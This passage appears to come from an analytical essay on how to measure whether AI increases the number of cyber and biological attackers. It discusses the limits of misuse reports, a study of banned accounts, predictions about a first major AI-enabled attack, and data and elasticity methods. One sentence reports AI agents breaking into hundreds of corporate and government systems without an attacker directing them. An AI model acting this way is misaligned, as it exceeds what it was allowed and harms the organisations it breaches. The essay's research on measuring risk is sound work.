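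An AI company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't appear in any company's records. Anthropic usually can't follow an operation after the attacker stops using Claude, so it may not know whether the attack succeeded.

Better detection can be mistaken for a change in the attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the damage. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and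 a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. A rising share of riskier accounts among them doesn't show that the number of attackers rose.

Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This fits the view that unskilled people can now do serious damage. But Claude graded each attacker's skill from the prompts and tools they used, which may be a poor guide to what they could do without a model.

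Safeguards also affect the record. Anthropic's filters are meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. If the filters work, few novices will appear in Anthropic's reports, even if many would try without the filters.

Above all, no report shows how many attacks would have happened in the same year without AI. A criminal who used Claude in 2026 might otherwise have carried out the same theft with ordinary tools, hired a programmer or given up. Cryptocurrency prices, wars and police work also affect the number of attacks, so a rise since 2023 wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

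### Nine predictions about a first major attack

Researchers can partly get around this problem by stating in advance what they expect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen. The predictions cover cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

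Stephen Casper, one of the authors, explained the project in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A "major" event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper thinks a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded model with private weights.

That expectation rules out only well-safeguarded private models, so it would be correct in most cases whether or not lower requirements bring more attackers. Predictions about the attackers would be more informative. If lower requirements bring in many newcomers, the first major attack is more likely to come from a lone person or a new group with little training. If the main limits are materials, access and organisation, it is more likely to come from an established group that already has specialists and suppliers.

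Even then, a single event would be weak evidence, because unusual people carry out rare attacks and either view allows for both kinds of attacker. Predictions about how an attack will happen remain untested until one occurs, so they can't show that the risk is low.

### Data that would answer it

To estimate how the number of attacks responds to cost, researchers need a count of attempts, including failures, from victims, police and insurers as well as AI companies. They also need to know what AI did in each attempt and whether the attacker had a record of earlier attacks. They should keep a separate count of cases in which no attacker directed the AI. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from four leading companies broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026.

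They could then compare a crime that AI has made much cheaper with a similar one that it hasn't. Suppose attempts at the first rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year while attempts at the second rise from 1,000 to 1,200. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, AI increased attempts by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. If it also cut the cost tenfold, the elasticity is

e = log(1.25) / log(10) ≈ 0.1

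If attempts at the first crime had risen to 12,000, the elasticity would be 1, and the population argument would look much stronger. Researchers would also have to check whether criminals had moved from the second crime to the first, because that shift would make the effect look larger than it is.

The attackers' histories matter as much as the total number of attempts. Governments can do a lot by pursuing established groups if those groups make most of the extra attempts, but safeguards on AI models become more important if most come from people with no earlier record.

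Theft from smart contracts may be the best place to start, because blockchains publicly record what thieves take. If the cost of searching for flaws has been deterring thieves, thefts from small contracts should multiply as models get cheaper. The pattern of thefts should change much less if thieves were already finding everything worth stealing, or if the difficulty of hiding the proceeds limits them.

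Biological attacks are too rare for counts of completed attacks to show whether lower costs bring more attackers. If the rate of serious attempts doubled from one every 20 years to one every 10, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in a decade, compared with 61% at the old rate. Researchers would have to count earlier steps, such as suspicious orders that DNA suppliers refuse, harmful requests that AI companies block and plots that police investigate. If screening stayed the same and these increased after a more capable model came out, mainly among people with no scientific training, that would suggest that lack of skill had been holding those people back.
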